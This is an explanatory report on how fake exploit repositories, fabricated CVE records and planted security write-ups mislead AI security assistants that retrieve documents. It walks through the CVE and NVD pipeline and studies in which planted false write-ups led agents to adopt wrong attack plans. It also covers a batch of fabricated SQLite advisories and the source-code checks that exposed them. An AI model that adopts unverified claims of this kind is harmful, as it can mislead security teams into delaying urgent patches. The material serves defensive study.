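# Fake exploit repositories and false vulnerability advisories as sources for AI security assistants

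## How vulnerability information is made, copied and retrieved

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets someone do what its makers or owners never meant to allow, such as reading another user's files or taking over a server. Since 1999, the international CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program has given publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identifiers consisting of "CVE", a year and a number, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw. The large public literature on these vulnerabilities includes official records, vendors' notices, blog posts, and exploits, which are programs that trigger a flaw on purpose. Some of this literature is wrong or malicious. Many security teams now ask questions of an assistant built on a language model, which fetches some of this literature and writes an answer from it.

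A security team uses the answers to decide whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own systems, what to patch and how soon, and which traces in logs or network traffic would reveal an attempt. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a directive that bases federal agencies' patching deadlines on four questions. These are whether the internet can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or full control. In the worst case, the agency has three days to patch. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, recommends the same four questions to any team. A team can answer the first by looking at its own network, but for the other three it mostly depends on what others have published.

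### The volume of 2026

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reported that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) considered anything from 70,000 to 100,000 realistic. Google's researchers saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. VulnCheck attributes most of the new finds to researchers working with AI, Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

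VulnCheck's total averages about 316 records a day. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, by the company's count, but a team has to read a lot to learn which ones, and it has less time than it used to. The median gap between a record's publication and the flaw's exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Teams therefore delegate work to AI. At an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described using AI to do a first analysis of flaws in other companies' components, fill in missing data and test whether a flaw is exploitable. Several implied that using AI to assess AI-written reports was becoming inevitable.

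### From a finding to a CVE record

Suppose someone finds that an image library crashes on a malformed file, and the library's maintainers fix the fault in version 2.5. The finder or the maintainers will want an identifier for it from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers and publish records. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted 506 CNAs in February 2026. Many are software makers, and others are open-source foundations, national response teams or vulnerability databases. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether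 a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the identifier.

A CNA should assign an identifier when it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, the vulnerability has been or will be disclosed, and the product falls within its remit. If it still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should "err on the side of assignment", because an identifier at least lets people discuss a doubtful issue. A CVE therefore identifies a claim that may not have been verified, but 54% of the researchers in a survey cited by Akhoundali and colleagues wrongly believed that a flaw gets a CVE only after verification.

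The CVE record is the public entry for the identifier. It must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose, and link to at least one public reference other than itself. A CNA that cannot yet determine the type or cause may add it later. The reference is often an advisory, a notice in which a vendor, project or database usually names the affected and fixed versions. The rules recommend, but do not require, that the record itself list fixed versions, which is the field a team most needs when deciding what to patch. The rules also allow a finder's own blog post to be the only reference supporting the finder's claim.

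Outsiders can add information at this first step. Where no CNA covers a product, anyone may fill in a public web form run by MITRE, the US non-profit that serves as the program's secretariat and as a CNA of last resort. The requester identifies what is affected, classifies the flaw and states a good-faith belief that the claim is unique and valid. Before publishing, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether reasonable evidence exists. The program's rules allow a last-resort CNA to save effort by not notifying suppliers that are not CNAs. MITRE expects the flaws it receives this way to be lower in risk and to affect software with limited distribution, and it tends to publish widely without adding much detail. An invented flaw in an obscure program would therefore appear in a record with little detail, and few readers would know enough to question it.

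The public can also report vulnerabilities to VulDB instead of using MITRE's form. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, the database is itself a CNA and passes each report to the responsible CNA if there is one. If that CNA rejects or disputes the report, VulDB continues processing it. After VulDB reserves an identifier, the entry can take several hours to appear on the official CVE site.

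Errors are harder to remove from vulnerability records than to introduce. A record can be reserved, published or rejected, and a published one can also carry a "disputed" tag, which the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* describes as either temporary or indefinite. A disputed record stays in circulation with an explanation attached. Rejection after publication is rare. *All American CVE Rejects*, from runZero, found 85 cases among roughly 40,000 records with a 2025 number. Few mistakes or infrequent rechecking of published records would explain that figure equally well.

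### Scores, product lists and copies

The image library's record passes from the CVE list to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards institute NIST runs. The NVD copies every CVE record and adds a severity score and a structured list of affected products to some of them, which NIST calls enrichment. NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would enrich only those that meet certain criteria. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the groups that qualify: flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws affecting US federal systems, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical. All other flaws still appear in the NVD, labelled as lowest priority. A flaw in a small image library would probably wait a long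 time for enrichment.

Severity is usually scored with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which computes a number from 0 to 10 from stated properties of the flaw, such as whether an attack works over a network, whether it needs a login and how much damage it does. The formula is fixed, but assessors choose the inputs. Akhoundali and colleagues cite research in which assessors disagreed with one another, and in which the same person scored the same flaw differently some months later. NIST has stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA has supplied one, so a reader of the NVD may see only the score from the organisation that published the record.

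An Authorized Data Publisher (ADP) is a body that may add data to another organisation's CVE record. CISA has done this since 2024, recording whether a public exploit or evidence of real attacks exists, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. Akhoundali and colleagues found such data in 132,646 of the 332,590 records they collected in February 2026, so an assistant cannot count on finding it.

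Other databases then copy what the CVE Program and the NVD have published. One is the GitHub Advisory Database (GHSA), run by GitHub, the largest site for hosting source code. According to GitHub, it combines advisories from projects on the site with records from the NVD and from programming-language communities such as Go, Python and Rust. GitHub staff review some of these entries. Unreviewed advisories arrive automatically from the NVD feed, and GitHub does not check them for validity or completeness. GitHub's alerting tool, Dependabot, therefore ignores them, but an assistant that searches by identifier may retrieve them unless somebody builds in a rule to exclude them. The Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV), a Google project, gathers GHSA and similar collections into one format with version ranges that a program can compare. Commercial vendors sell feeds that mix copied records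 with their own research.

An unchecked claim can appear in four or five reputable databases when each copies the same record. Their agreement then doesn't confirm the claim, but an assistant that counts sources will count each database as separate confirmation.

According to GitHub, anyone can also use a link on a GHSA advisory to suggest changes or additions to any detail, including the affected versions, and give a reason. The form opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. When GitHub (2022) introduced the scheme, it assigned researchers from its Security Lab to review these requests, which is more scrutiny than the unreviewed entries get.

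### Exploit code and articles

Meanwhile, people write about the flaw and try to exploit it. An exploit repository is a public code repository whose owner claims that it holds a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) for a named CVE. Older outlets have some form of editing. Reviewers can verify exploits on Exploit-DB, and Metasploit packages its exploits in a uniform framework for professional testers. On GitHub, people upload code without such editing. Akhoundali and colleagues found that GitHub has been the leading place for sharing exploits since 2018. They collected 19,572 repositories that each named between one and ten CVEs and together covered only about 2.5% of all CVEs. The median delay between a CVE record and its first repository fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. Some repositories named CVE identifiers for which the researchers could find no record.

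Activity around exploit repositories also affects EPSS, FIRST's estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The Leiden researchers devised a measure of how many distinct GitHub users create, star or copy repositories for a given CVE, and version 5 of EPSS uses a modified form of it. They wanted to measure attention, so they did not test whether the exploits worked. Attention correlates with real exploitation in their data, but an assistant that cites both a popular repository and a raised EPSS score may be citing the same burst of interest twice.

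Making a web page believable takes even less effort than setting up a GitHub account, because anyone can publish a page about a CVE under any name and design. News sites, vendors' research blogs and pages generated automatically from the CVE feed all compete for the same searches.

### How an assistant retrieves it

Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. The assistant turns the question into a search of the web or a stored collection. A search system finds passages that share words with the query or resemble it in meaning, and ranks them. The assistant gives the model the text of the top few passages along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. The ranking mostly measures how well a passage matches the question. Whether the passage is true has little effect on its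 rank, unless the designer has added a preference for certain sources.

A CVE identifier is a rare string, so when an assistant searches for one, any page that repeats it matches strongly. In the first days after publication there may be only a handful of such pages, so an outsider's page can easily rank among the top results. The flaw is also likely to be newer than the model's training data, in which case the model learned nothing about it in training that it could check the page against. Some assistants also act as agents, which can download a repository and run what is in it.

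### Four faults

The bad material in this chain comes in four forms, and each needs its own kind of check.

- A trojanised exploit is code that somebody presents as an exploit but that attacks the person or agent who runs it. The CVE it names may be perfectly real.
- A non-working exploit does its user no harm and does not trigger the flaw. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written ones are now common for high-profile flaws.
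- A false record is a CVE record or advisory that describes a flaw that does not exist, as the invented SQLite records did, or that gives wrong facts about a real one.
- A correct record copied wrongly starts out sound and goes bad on the way. The image library's maintainers write "before 2.5", a copyist turns this into "2.5 and earlier", and people who have installed the fix learn that they are still exposed.

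Copying also goes wrong for mundane reasons. At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a Linux supplier, described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms when companies try to match a flaw to the products they ship.

These faults harm the three decisions to different degrees. A false record mostly wastes patching effort, though one that lists the wrong fixed version can leave a system vulnerable. The harm from a non-working exploit is harder to notice. A team may run it, see nothing happen and wrongly conclude that its server is safe, or write a detection rule that matches the broken code but no real attack. A trojanised exploit can compromise the machine used to assess the vulnerability.

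Much false vulnerability information can arise without malice. In *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of Little CMS, an open-source colour-management library, describes two cases. In the first, someone took a minor flaw that the maintainer had already fixed and turned it into a CVE that, in his view, greatly exaggerated the problem. In the second, he added a comment to safe code as bait, suggesting that it might overflow. Within days he was receiving "high importance" reports of the nonexistent flaw, with no steps to reproduce it. This is one annoyed maintainer's account, but participants at the CVE Program's forum described the same pattern, including reports that referred to files and functions that did not exist. They added that obviously sloppy submissions were disappearing and that wrong reports now often looked professional.

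A careless report and a planted one may well mislead an assistant in the same way, since both are fluent text containing the right identifier. The difference matters to the people who build the assistant's defences, because a deceiver can study a filter and adapt to it, while careless authors don't know the filter exists and get reports past it because they produce so many. Checks on the author, such as the age of an account, may stop some deceivers but won't stop an honest person who trusted a chatbot. Checks on the claim itself, such as whether the named function exists in the source code, apply to both kinds of report.

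## What language models do with false vulnerability documents

A false write-up misleads a security team only if the assistant relies on it. Researchers measure that reliance with an adoption rate, the share of trials in which the model's answer or plan depends on a false claim that appears only in the planted document. An agent that repeats the claim but continues with the correct plan has not adopted it. Published rates for security agents range from 0% to 100%. Most of the variation seems to come from what other information the model had, such as its training, the source code, or a second document that contradicted the false one.

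### Answering from memory

Models remember individual CVEs badly, which is one reason to give them documents. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE identifiers from the GitHub Advisory Database and 100 fake ones generated by a script, which they had checked were not in the NVD. The prompt asked for a title, affected product and version, severity, type of weakness, publication date and description. An evaluator judged 96% of the answers believable for the real identifiers and 97% for the fake ones. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether each fake identifier was real or fake, and it flagged none as fake.

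The believable answers were mostly wrong. Of the 100 descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for real identifiers, 95 had nothing to do with the true advisory, three had a slight connection and two had a substantial one. ChatGPT did much better when given the text of a real advisory and asked for its identifier, naming the right one 94 times out of 100. When given the advisories it had made up for the real identifiers, it named the original identifier once.

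Abdullah and colleagues ran these tests between April and June 2024, on versions of ChatGPT that have long been superseded, and relied on one person's judgement. Their prompt for writing advisories also told the model to return only the labelled fields, which left little room to express doubt. The 97% figure may therefore overstate how readily even that model would have invented an advisory in ordinary conversation. An assistant with retrieval has an advantage because it can look up the identifier and find that no record exists.

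### The description of another flaw

Retrieval can also return a genuine record for the wrong CVE. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025) tested three small open models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B) by asking how an attacker could exploit each of 500 CVEs. The CVEs had severity scores above 8.5, and 50 came from each year from 2016 to 2025. In separate versions of the test, the prompt included the correct NVD description, a general explanation of what a CVE is, or the description of a CVE with the same final digits but a different year. The researchers had seen ChatGPT's web search mix up CVEs in this way when they asked about identifiers that did not exist.

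They did not score the answers for accuracy. Their measure, LEA, instead estimates where each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer came from. A model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers, and LEA uses the vectors at the model's input, before the model has combined the words with one another. A vector depends on a set of others if some weighted sum of them reproduces it. LEA applies this test twice to each token of the answer:

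- If the token's vector already depends on the vectors of the question, LEA credits the question.
- If it is independent of the question but becomes dependent once the retrieved text is added, LEA credits the retrieved text.
- If it stays independent in both cases, LEA credits the model's own knowledge.

For one CVE from 2025, this gave 61% to the retrieved text, 26% to the model's knowledge and 13% to the question.

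The measure distinguished answers based on a correct description from those based on the general explanation or no document, with 93% to 97% accuracy depending on the model. It could not identify wrong descriptions. For both old and new CVEs, the shares were almost the same when the models received another CVE's description as when they received the right one.

CVE-2024-5756, for example, is a flaw in a WordPress email newsletter plugin that lets an attacker insert database commands. When Gemma was given no document, it described a flaw in VMware's server software. When it was given the wrong description, it explained an attack on a different WordPress plugin and presented this as CVE-2024-5756.

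LEA mostly detects shared wording, so an answer that quoted the wrong description to dispute it would also score as drawn from the text. The study therefore doesn't show how often models adopted the wrong descriptions, although Gemma appears to have done so in the example. The models also had little chance to detect the error. The correct description in that example never mentions its own identifier, and if the substituted descriptions also omitted theirs, only a model that had memorized the CVE could have detected the mismatch. An assistant can make such mismatches visible by keeping each passage it gives the model attached to its own identifier.

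Besides mixing up identifiers, models can be misled by accurate documents that answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with search agents by slightly altering benchmark questions and adding accurate documents that answered the altered versions to the agents' collections. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. It fell further when the added documents came later in the search or looked more like a direct answer. Vulnerability databases contain many similar entries, such as those for two flaws in the same plugin that the maintainers fixed one release apart.

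### Planted write-ups

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested an agent that searched a store of 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by meaning. They planted deliberately false write-ups of their own in a private copy of the store. Each looked like an ordinary public write-up, centred on a single false claim, and took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The false write-ups gave the model no instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would have found nothing.

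The researchers first tested the agent on 11 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice systems with a deliberate flaw to find and exploit, and then on 11 real CVEs. The challenges came from Dreamhack, a site that people discuss mainly in Korean, so there were few English write-ups besides the planted ones. The researchers used two generations of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated selected tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

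In some runs, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge's files to test whether it would adopt the claim after reading it. In others, the agent had its normal tools and had to search for the write-up itself. Where necessary, they withheld the correct write-ups. They counted a claim as adopted when the agent's strategy depended on it and it was found only in the planted document.

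Some of the false claims did not fool the agent even when it was given the document. Others fooled Opus 4 but not Opus 4.6, and a third group fooled both. The table compares results across companies, sorted by the agent's mistake. All of these results come from tests without correct competing documents, a condition the researchers call information monopoly.

| The agent's mistake | Claude | GPT-5.3 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
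|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed a real flaw | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pursued a false lead | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Found the right type of flaw but attacked it wrongly | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All challenges | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

These perfect scores suggest that when one company's model accepts a false claim that nothing contradicts, the other companies' models are likely to accept it too. They don't mean that every false write-up will work. The comparison covers nine of the 11 challenges, and only five for Claude.

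Search offered little protection. In the successful attacks where the agent ran its own searches, the planted document ranked at or near the top of the results. In many of the unsuccessful attacks, the agent also retrieved and read the document but then rejected it.

### What the agent is able to check

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by the evidence the agent could use against a claim. This evidence can come from the material in front of it, such as source code and configuration files, or from knowledge it gained in training. They sort claims into three levels on this basis.

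- A claim is code-verifiable if the material in front of the agent is enough to confirm or refute it. Suppose a write-up says that an image library checks a picture's width before copying it into memory. An agent with the library's source code can look for the check. In one of the challenges, the agent retrieved the false write-up, found code that contradicted it and rejected the claim. Adoption at this level was close to zero.
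- A claim is knowledge-verifiable if the local material does not settle it but the model learned enough in training to judge it. The example is CVE-2025-49844, a flaw in the scripting component of the database Redis. An earlier model generation adopted the false claim about it, while Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.
- A claim is runtime-dependent if neither source is enough, because the answer lies in how some outside component behaves when it runs. One challenge turned on how a system library interprets network addresses in an unusual format. The challenge's files did not include the library, and the agent accepted the false account. Adoption at this level was nearly universal.

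The results on real CVEs all come from Opus 4.6 and differ sharply with the age of the flaw. The model rejected the false claims about three famous older flaws, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring. It adopted the false claims about seven of the eight flaws that became public after its training data ended, each at a rate of 100%. The exception was a flaw in Redis. The seven included flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, Oracle E-Business Suite and the encryption library OpenSSL, with severity scores from 8.8 to 10. Most of the planted claims described safeguards that supposedly hindered attackers, so a team that believed them might have put off an urgent patch.

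The contrast between old and new CVEs is the strongest part of this evidence. The three levels are less reliable as an explanation, because the researchers assigned CVEs to levels partly by whether the model adopted the claim. The finding that runtime-dependent claims succeed is therefore partly true by definition. The researchers also don't report how many runs each 0% or 100% is based on.

The boundary between levels can also shift with what the agent happens to read. The same paper elsewhere lists the challenge in which local code refuted the false claim as one where the agent adopted the claim, and also as a runtime-dependent case.

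A runtime-dependent claim may also be easier to check than the name suggests. Park and colleagues note that none of their agents tried to identify a component's exact version or test its behaviour. Redis, OpenSSL and several of the other products are open source, so an agent could have downloaded the code and looked for at least some of the supposed safeguards. SharePoint's code is closed, so the agent would have needed a test installation. The researchers accept that agents with these abilities could move some claims out of the runtime-dependent group.

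### When models follow the text and when they keep to memory

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved document and what the model learned in training, or between two retrieved documents. These conflicts occur even when no one has planted false documents. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a finding that Google searches return conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

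Earlier experiments on these conflicts seem to contradict one another. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed one about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the false documents. Longpre's team replaced a name in an existing passage, but the rest of the passage still fit the original answer. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. Someone who writes a false vulnerability report from scratch will normally produce a document like those Xie's team used.

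In his own experiment, Jeripity Venkata put one sentence with a wrong answer in front of each of 450 trivia questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer from that sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second version, Claude switched to the wrong answer on 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the well-known ones. A CVE from last week is more obscure than any film in the test, since the model has no earlier answer to keep, which fits how Opus 4.6 behaved with old and new CVEs.

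One independent researcher ran the experiment with single sentences about general knowledge, so the exact percentages may not apply to long technical documents.

The task also affects whether a model relies on a document in its prompt or on its own knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, with a distracting passage in the prompt. The model was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

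GPT-5.2 can rely too much on a document in one task and too little in another. When the researchers told it to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with an agreeing one.

Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage several times increased the model's reliance on it at least as much as adding an explanation did. The remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared most often. If four databases carry copies of the same false record, the repetition may therefore increase the model's confidence in it.

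Small changes in how a question is worded can also change a model's answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements, mainly about capital cities. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, and most models relied on it more for better-known countries. A coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to accept it, typically by 19 percentage points. Rewording the question without changing the facts could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 points. Two analysts who word a question about the same CVE differently could therefore get different answers from an assistant, even if it retrieves the same documents. Some of the models tested are very small or very old (one family is GPT-2, from 2019), so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

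Language models generally follow the text they are given, but they can fail to do so when programming. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told three small Llama 3 models that a function they had just used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models kept using the old function most of the time. An assistant built on such a model could read a correct advisory and still ignore it when writing code. This risk is separate from the risk that someone has planted flawed code among the assistant's examples.

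### Records that changed after training

An assistant that simply trusted its memory more would miss real corrections to vulnerability records. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 of the roughly 200,000 vulnerabilities found over the past decade have since had their records changed. If a model learned that version 2.5 of a library fixes a flaw, and the maintainers later correct this to 2.6, the assistant has to follow the new record. Following a planted document likewise means giving up what the model learned in favour of newer text.

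Zhou and colleagues asked models about high-severity vulnerability records from before 2024 that changed during 2024, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness. Without retrieval, five models scored between 0.29 and 0.36. Basic retrieval did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.28, because the search found almost none of the needed facts. The search confused neighbouring CVE numbers, which often belong to similar flaws with similar descriptions.

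The researchers then tried to keep each record in one piece, labelled it with its identifier, and made the search weight matching words three times as heavily as similar meaning. With these changes, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83. They also trained two small open models to prefer the new version of a record to the old one. These models scored 0.83 and 0.88 with the improved search, but only 0.26 and 0.24 without it.

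Nearly all the improvement therefore came from finding the right record. The paper's introduction seems to swap two of the measures and gives a different dataset size, so the results table is more reliable. The commercial models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old, but a current model would still have trouble answering correctly if the search returned the wrong record.

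Zhou and colleagues took their records from official sources, so their models could safely prefer the newer text. On the open web, an assistant also has to check who published a document and when, so developers rank sources by authority.

### Asking the model to verify

The simplest defence in *Poisoned Playbooks* is to tell the agent to separate the claims it can verify using the available material from those it cannot. Park and colleagues tested this instruction on five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, where the agent had previously adopted every false claim. Adoption fell to 0% in four challenges and to about 0% in the fifth. The agent marked the claims as unsupported and went back to a plan based on the source code.

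In all five challenges, the agent had other evidence it could use. For a new flaw in a closed product, there may be no code to read, and the paper gives no results for this instruction on the seven CVEs where adoption was 100%. In such cases the agent might well label the claim as unverified, but it still wouldn't know whether an attack works.

Other instructions can make models more likely to follow false text. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence every time. Developers often give this instruction to stop a model from making things up, but it also removes any resistance the model had to false text. When he told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. The open models followed it more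 often despite the warning, Llama 4 Maverick 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

That warning is better suited to famous films than to CVEs. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the trivia questions correctly and Claude 52%, and ChatGPT did far worse in 2024 when given only CVE identifiers. For vulnerabilities, it makes more sense to tell the model to check the claim against evidence than to trust its memory.

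Retrieving several documents helps if at least one is correct. Park and colleagues report that this substantially reduced adoption, but they give no figure. If no correct document exists yet, a wider search only returns more weak material. Park and colleagues also expect deceivers to adapt, for example by publishing several false documents that agree with one another or by imitating official notices, but they did not test this. Sun and colleagues' finding on repetition suggests that agreement among planted documents could be a serious problem.

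Park and colleagues think that restricting the agent to established sources may be the strongest practical defence. This does little harm when the flaw is old, like the one in Log4j, but for a flaw disclosed yesterday it removes much of the information that makes the assistant useful. They recommend that an agent treat any plan that rests mainly on one unverifiable claim as provisional, and look for more evidence or ask a person.

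For patching, a team could also refuse to let an unverified claim lower the urgency of a fix. This would have reduced the effect of the planted claims about safeguards, but it would not stop false records that exaggerate a flaw.

### Tests on newer models

The four commercial models in *Poisoned Playbooks* all have successors, and the small open models that Fayyazi and colleagues used were well behind the best commercial ones even in 2025. Researchers have begun testing later models on more general false claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated web in which one agent spreads fabricated claims among five honest agents. It uses 540 claims from eight fields, of which computing is the closest to vulnerability research, and its models include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. *Does a Tool Result Carry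 More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports three studies with Claude Opus 5 on an artificial task, and its question is relevant to any assistant that receives search results through a tool.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) offers a useful way to score such tests. The researchers plant wrong values in search results, and a second model records which value the answer uses and whether it includes a warning to the user. Saying "according to the search results" does not count as a warning. The grading instructions forbid the second model from deciding what is true.

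That rule addresses a known weakness. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 50 answers. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o had rejected an answer that matched the answer key because the answer conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

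These general tests don't show how the newest models handle false write-ups about CVEs, and neither would repeating the *Poisoned Playbooks* experiment with the same 11 CVEs. Later models have probably been trained on data about flaws that were new to Opus 4.6, so they might reject the false claims from memory, as Opus 4.6 did with Redis. A fair test needs CVEs published after a model's training data ends, so each generation of models needs a new set.

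## Checking that a CVE record describes a real flaw

In the last week of July 2026, the owner of a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine built into other programs, and the rest concerned an image library and an audio library. Some of the supposed flaws already had CVE records, which linked to the advisories as references. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined the advisories for the security company JFrog and judged 54 of them fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

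Six of the SQLite entries had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8. Berger reports that the NVD quickly marked the flaws as critical and that CISA agreed in the data it added. Red Hat scored one of the nonexistent flaws 10.0 and had lowered the score only to 7.6 by the next day. On 29 July, SQLite's lead developer wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that security analysts had begun emailing him about the records that morning. Two days later, Coopersmith (2026) reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch.

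For a few days, official sources consistently reported several critical flaws, even though the evidence against those flaws was available in SQLite's public source code.

### JFrog's checks

All six entries described a "use after free", an error in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to take control of the program.

JFrog's researchers downloaded SQLite's official source code and looked at the exact versions the advisories named. They compiled SQLite in isolated containers and ran the SQL statements each advisory offered as proof, using AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors.

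CVE-2026-51302, which had a severity score of 9.8, described a supposed flaw involving a function called `exprComputeOperands()` in SQLite 3.41.0. SQLite's developers added that function in mid-2025, years after they released 3.41.0. The advisory also blamed a second function for freeing memory too early, but that function frees no memory. It returns the numbers of temporary registers to a list so SQLite can reuse them.

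An assistant has to search the version of the code that the advisory names. It could easily search the newest code by mistake, where it would find `exprComputeOperands()` and might count that as confirmation.

The advisory for CVE-2026-51296 cites lines 3555 and 3575 of json.c, but that file has only 2,706 lines in version 3.41.0. The researchers found the named function much earlier in the file and saw no memory error in it.

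For CVE-2026-51303, the author claimed that version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw. The researchers compared that release with the one before it and found no change to expr.c, the file where the fix should have been.

Running the proof code was less conclusive than reading the source. None of the six examples triggered a memory error, but only three ran normally. The other three contained invalid SQL or malformed data, so SQLite rejected them before reaching the allegedly flawed code. Such a failure discredits the proof but doesn't rule out that some other input could trigger the flaw.

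### An order for the checks

A team can run the quickest checks first to rule out most invented flaws before anyone compiles any code. The times in the table are rough estimates for an open-source product.

| Check | Finding that counts against the record | Rough cost | Can an assistant do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the CVE record | The responsible CNA has rejected it | Seconds | Yes |
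| Maintainer's security page | A well-kept page omits or denies the flaw | A minute or two | Yes |
| Cited code in the cited version | The function, file or line is not there | Minutes | Yes, if the source is public |
| Fix | The "fixed" release leaves the relevant code unchanged | Minutes to half an hour | Yes, if the source is public |
| Reproduction | Valid proof code reaches the function and nothing goes wrong | An hour to several days | Only with an isolated test system and a person's permission |

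An assistant should fetch the live record for the first check, because a copy may not show that the record was later rejected. Berger counts empty product fields as a warning sign, but a participant in Hipp's forum thread complains that MITRE routinely enters "n/a" for the affected product. A missing product name may therefore mean only that MITRE published the record.

SQLite's developers keep a page about the CVEs reported against their software, and none of the six entries appeared there. Their absence was informative because the page is well kept. Many projects have no such page, and some don't know that a record exists, so silence from them isn't evidence either way. Johansson (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, describes how the developers of Kamailio, a server for internet phone calls, learned from a mailing list that VulDB had published four CVEs against it.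 They had mistaken an email about the matter for spam because it was vague and came from an unfamiliar server.

If the cited code does not exist in the cited version, the record is wrong as written, but an honest finder may have given the wrong version number for a real flaw. The next step is to find a version that contains the code and read it to see whether the described sequence of events could happen. If the product is closed source, a team has to skip this check and usually the next one.

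An invented fix is strong evidence against a record, but a missing fix is only weak evidence, because CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. Maintainers can also repair a fault in a different file from the one an advisory names, so it helps to compare the whole release. Even when a fix is real, the CVE Program (2022) notes in its dispute policy that a patch for a bug does not prove that the bug was a vulnerability.

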